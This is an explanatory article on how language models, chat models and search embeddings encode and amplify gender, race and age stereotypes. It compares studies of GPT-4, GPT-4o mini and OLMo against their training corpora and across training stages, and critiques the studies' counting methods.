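In one answer, GPT-4 paired "girl" with five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" with two humanities subjects and five sciences. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43, where zero means no association and 1 is the maximum. In another answer, it labelled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant words "black", for a score of 1.

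The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, with 33,600 prompts and found associations that matched 19 of 21 stereotypes. Larger models tended to have higher bias scores, so their extra capacity to learn exceptions did not remove the associations.

The score doesn't measure how strong an association is inside the model. If a model gives "boy" a probability of 55 percent for every science and "girl" 55 percent for every humanities subject, and always writes the more likely label, it scores 1. A weak association can therefore look like a complete division, just as a classifier exaggerates a skew by always picking the more likely answer.

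Bai's group also tested the models' decisions. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a couple, Julia and Ben, and then had to suggest which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to assign the wedding workshop to Julia. Across the eight models, decisions put the disadvantaged group in the worse position more than half the time, though the bias was weaker than in the word task. GPT-4 was less biased when it judged one person at a time. It answered yes 91 percent of the time when asked whether female students should study science.

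The odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.68 times as high for each one-point rise in the association score. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt for this comparison, so the list it had just written may have influenced its decision. The relationship could be weaker when a user asks only for the decision.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and stronger ones have replaced them. But *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) still found bias in ten leading models.

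### Younger women and older men

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examines a stereotype that can be checked against census data. Working men and women in the US don't differ systematically in age, yet in about 1.4 million online images and videos, women were consistently younger than men. On the film site IMDb, female celebrities were on average 6.5 years younger than male celebrities.

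Language models link the same ideas. The researchers used vectors from GPT-2 Large to place 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", on one scale from female to male and another from young to old. Categories closer to the male end also tended to be closer to the old end, with a correlation of 0.87 between the two scales. Eight other models gave similar results.

They also had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI chat model, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. The women in these résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. Compared with the people in résumés written without a name, the women were younger and the men were older.

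When the model scored the résumés from 1 to 100, older applicants got higher scores, and age raised men's scores more than women's. The difference was 0.04 points per year of age, or only 1.2 points over 30 years, but that can still change how similar applicants rank.

Guilbeault and colleagues say that ChatGPT amplifies the bias. Their evidence shows that its age gap between women and men is larger than the gap in the census, which is roughly zero, but not that it is larger than the gap in its training text. If that text portrays women as three years younger than men, ChatGPT's gap of 1.6 years would be a reduction.

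### The vectors behind search

Search systems often turn a query and each document into vectors and rank the documents by similarity, so they depend on embeddings more directly than chat models do. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, traced how gender affects the scores in five small open models. They used 118 queries for which gender should be irrelevant, with male, female and neutral versions of each document.

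They copied internal values from one version of a document into the processing of another to measure which parts of the model caused the difference in score. They concluded that the gender signal begins in the input vectors. The design almost guarantees this result, because the documents differ only in their gendered words. The more informative finding is that, in most of the models, a few attention heads (components that pass information between words) in the last layers carried the difference into the final vector.

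The same heads also help match words in the document to those in the query. For the query "when is a partner too tall?", a neutral document that says "partner" gains an advantage because it repeats the word. Chen and colleagues could shift the scores towards male or female documents by adding a gender vector at these heads, but doing so may disturb the matching that makes a search useful.

Larger commercial embeddings contain gender information too. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large to embed admissions files (résumés, essays, letters and transcripts). A linear model could predict applicants' gender from the vectors with an AUC of 99.6 percent, which means that, given a randomly chosen man and woman, it could tell which was which 99.6 percent of the time.

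Recommendation letters usually say "he" or "she", so the vectors may just preserve the gender stated in the letters, which is different from learning a stereotype. But if past admissions decisions were biased, a program trained on those decisions can use the vectors to treat men and women differently, even if no field in the data records gender.

Bai's group found a more direct sign of stereotypes in OpenAI's embeddings. WEAT scores from text-embedding-3 models correlated with GPT-4's word association scores at 0.36 across individual prompts and 0.72 when averaged by stereotype. None of these studies compares the vectors with their training text.

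### Is a language model more biased than its corpus?

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) made that comparison between text generated by OLMo 7B and its open training corpus, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 appeared more often with female words than with male ones. They also had the model continue 23 openings, such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ...", under four settings, which gave 4,600 responses per occupation.

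The bias score is the average distance from an even gender split, so 0.25 corresponds to an average split of 75 to 25, whichever gender is in the majority. The corpus scored 0.25, and the base model, trained only on that corpus, scored 0.35, or 85 to 15. From the corpus to the model, women's share fell in nearly every sector, including by 5.7 percentage points in computing and mathematics and 14.1 in installation and repair. It rose by 2.7 points in cleaning.

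This looks like amplification relative to the training data, but the group's counting method could explain some of it, because they discarded every response that contained both male and female words. Suppose that 75 percent of gendered words are male and each response contains two, chosen independently. Then 56 percent of responses are entirely male and 6 percent entirely female, so men make up 90 percent of the responses that remain. The real distortion is smaller because the words in a response usually refer to the same person. But the corpus figure comes from single sentences, which contain fewer gendered words, so discarding mixed cases distorts it less. Counting passages of equal length in the responses and the corpus would give a fairer comparison.

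In an earlier comparison, Bommasani and Liang found slightly less bias in GPT-2's output than in the training text. The two results may differ because of the models, the prompts or the way bias was counted, so it isn't safe to assume that language models generally exaggerate the bias in their training text.

Few other studies could settle the matter. The ELMo and Dutch BERT researchers had the full training text and could compare it with the vectors on a common scale, as Ethayarajh's group did for word2vec. Bai's and Guilbeault's groups couldn't do this for the commercial chat models because the companies don't publish their training text. Some biases may not come from the training text. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that models can also develop new ones.

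### After preference training

Thaler's group tested two further versions of OLMo 7B. One had also trained on example answers, and the other had then gone through preference training. These are the changes in women's share compared with the corpus, in percentage points:

| Sector | Corpus only | Example answers added | Preference training added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
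| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Computing and mathematics | −5.7 | +18.5 | +46.6 |
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |

The average distance from an even split fell from 0.35 to 0.21 after training on the example answers, then rose to 0.25 after preference training. The corpus also scores 0.25, but it has too few women in most occupations, while the final model has too many. The bias reversed in computing and science, but women's share rose much less in construction and repair.

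Thaler and colleagues point to the preference data as a likely cause, since the preferred answers had a smaller gender imbalance (12.8 percent) than the rejected ones (20.4 percent). But the base model was prompted to complete sentences and the later versions to answer questions, so training may not explain the whole shift.

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed a newer model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, through the same stages and one more, which rewards correct answers to checkable tasks. They collected 9,600 stories about workers in 15 occupations, from prompts that gave no gender. The odds that a story was about a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after training on example answers, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after the last stage. If half of the base model's stories about an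 occupation were about women, the share would rise to 70, 73 and then 76 percent.

The increase over the base model is well supported, but the steady rise from stage to stage is less certain because the error range for preference training, 1.65 to 4.65, includes the other two estimates.

Later training reduced the general shortage of women much more than it changed the division of jobs by gender, which kept its stereotyped order. Across all versions, the odds of a woman were more than a thousand times as high for a secretary as for a carpenter. The shortage of women and the division of jobs are also visible in ELMo's pronoun counts.

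Word counts in the example answers don't explain the shift. Female words were only 7.7 percent more common than male ones, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. A model that copied these associations would have written about more men. Gadhia and colleagues didn't compare OLMo 3 with the corpus from its first stage of training, although that corpus is also openly available.

When the prompt did state a gender, further training affected stories about men and women differently. Stories about men became clearly more varied in content at every stage. Stories about women became slightly more varied after training on example answers, but after the later stages they were no more varied than the base model's.

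Preference training may also teach a model to avoid requests that look prejudiced without removing the underlying associations. The models in Bai's study refused about 20 percent of the decision prompts, most often those about guilt and weapons, but they never refused the word task. However, the researchers didn't test the models before preference training, so the associations may have been stronger then.
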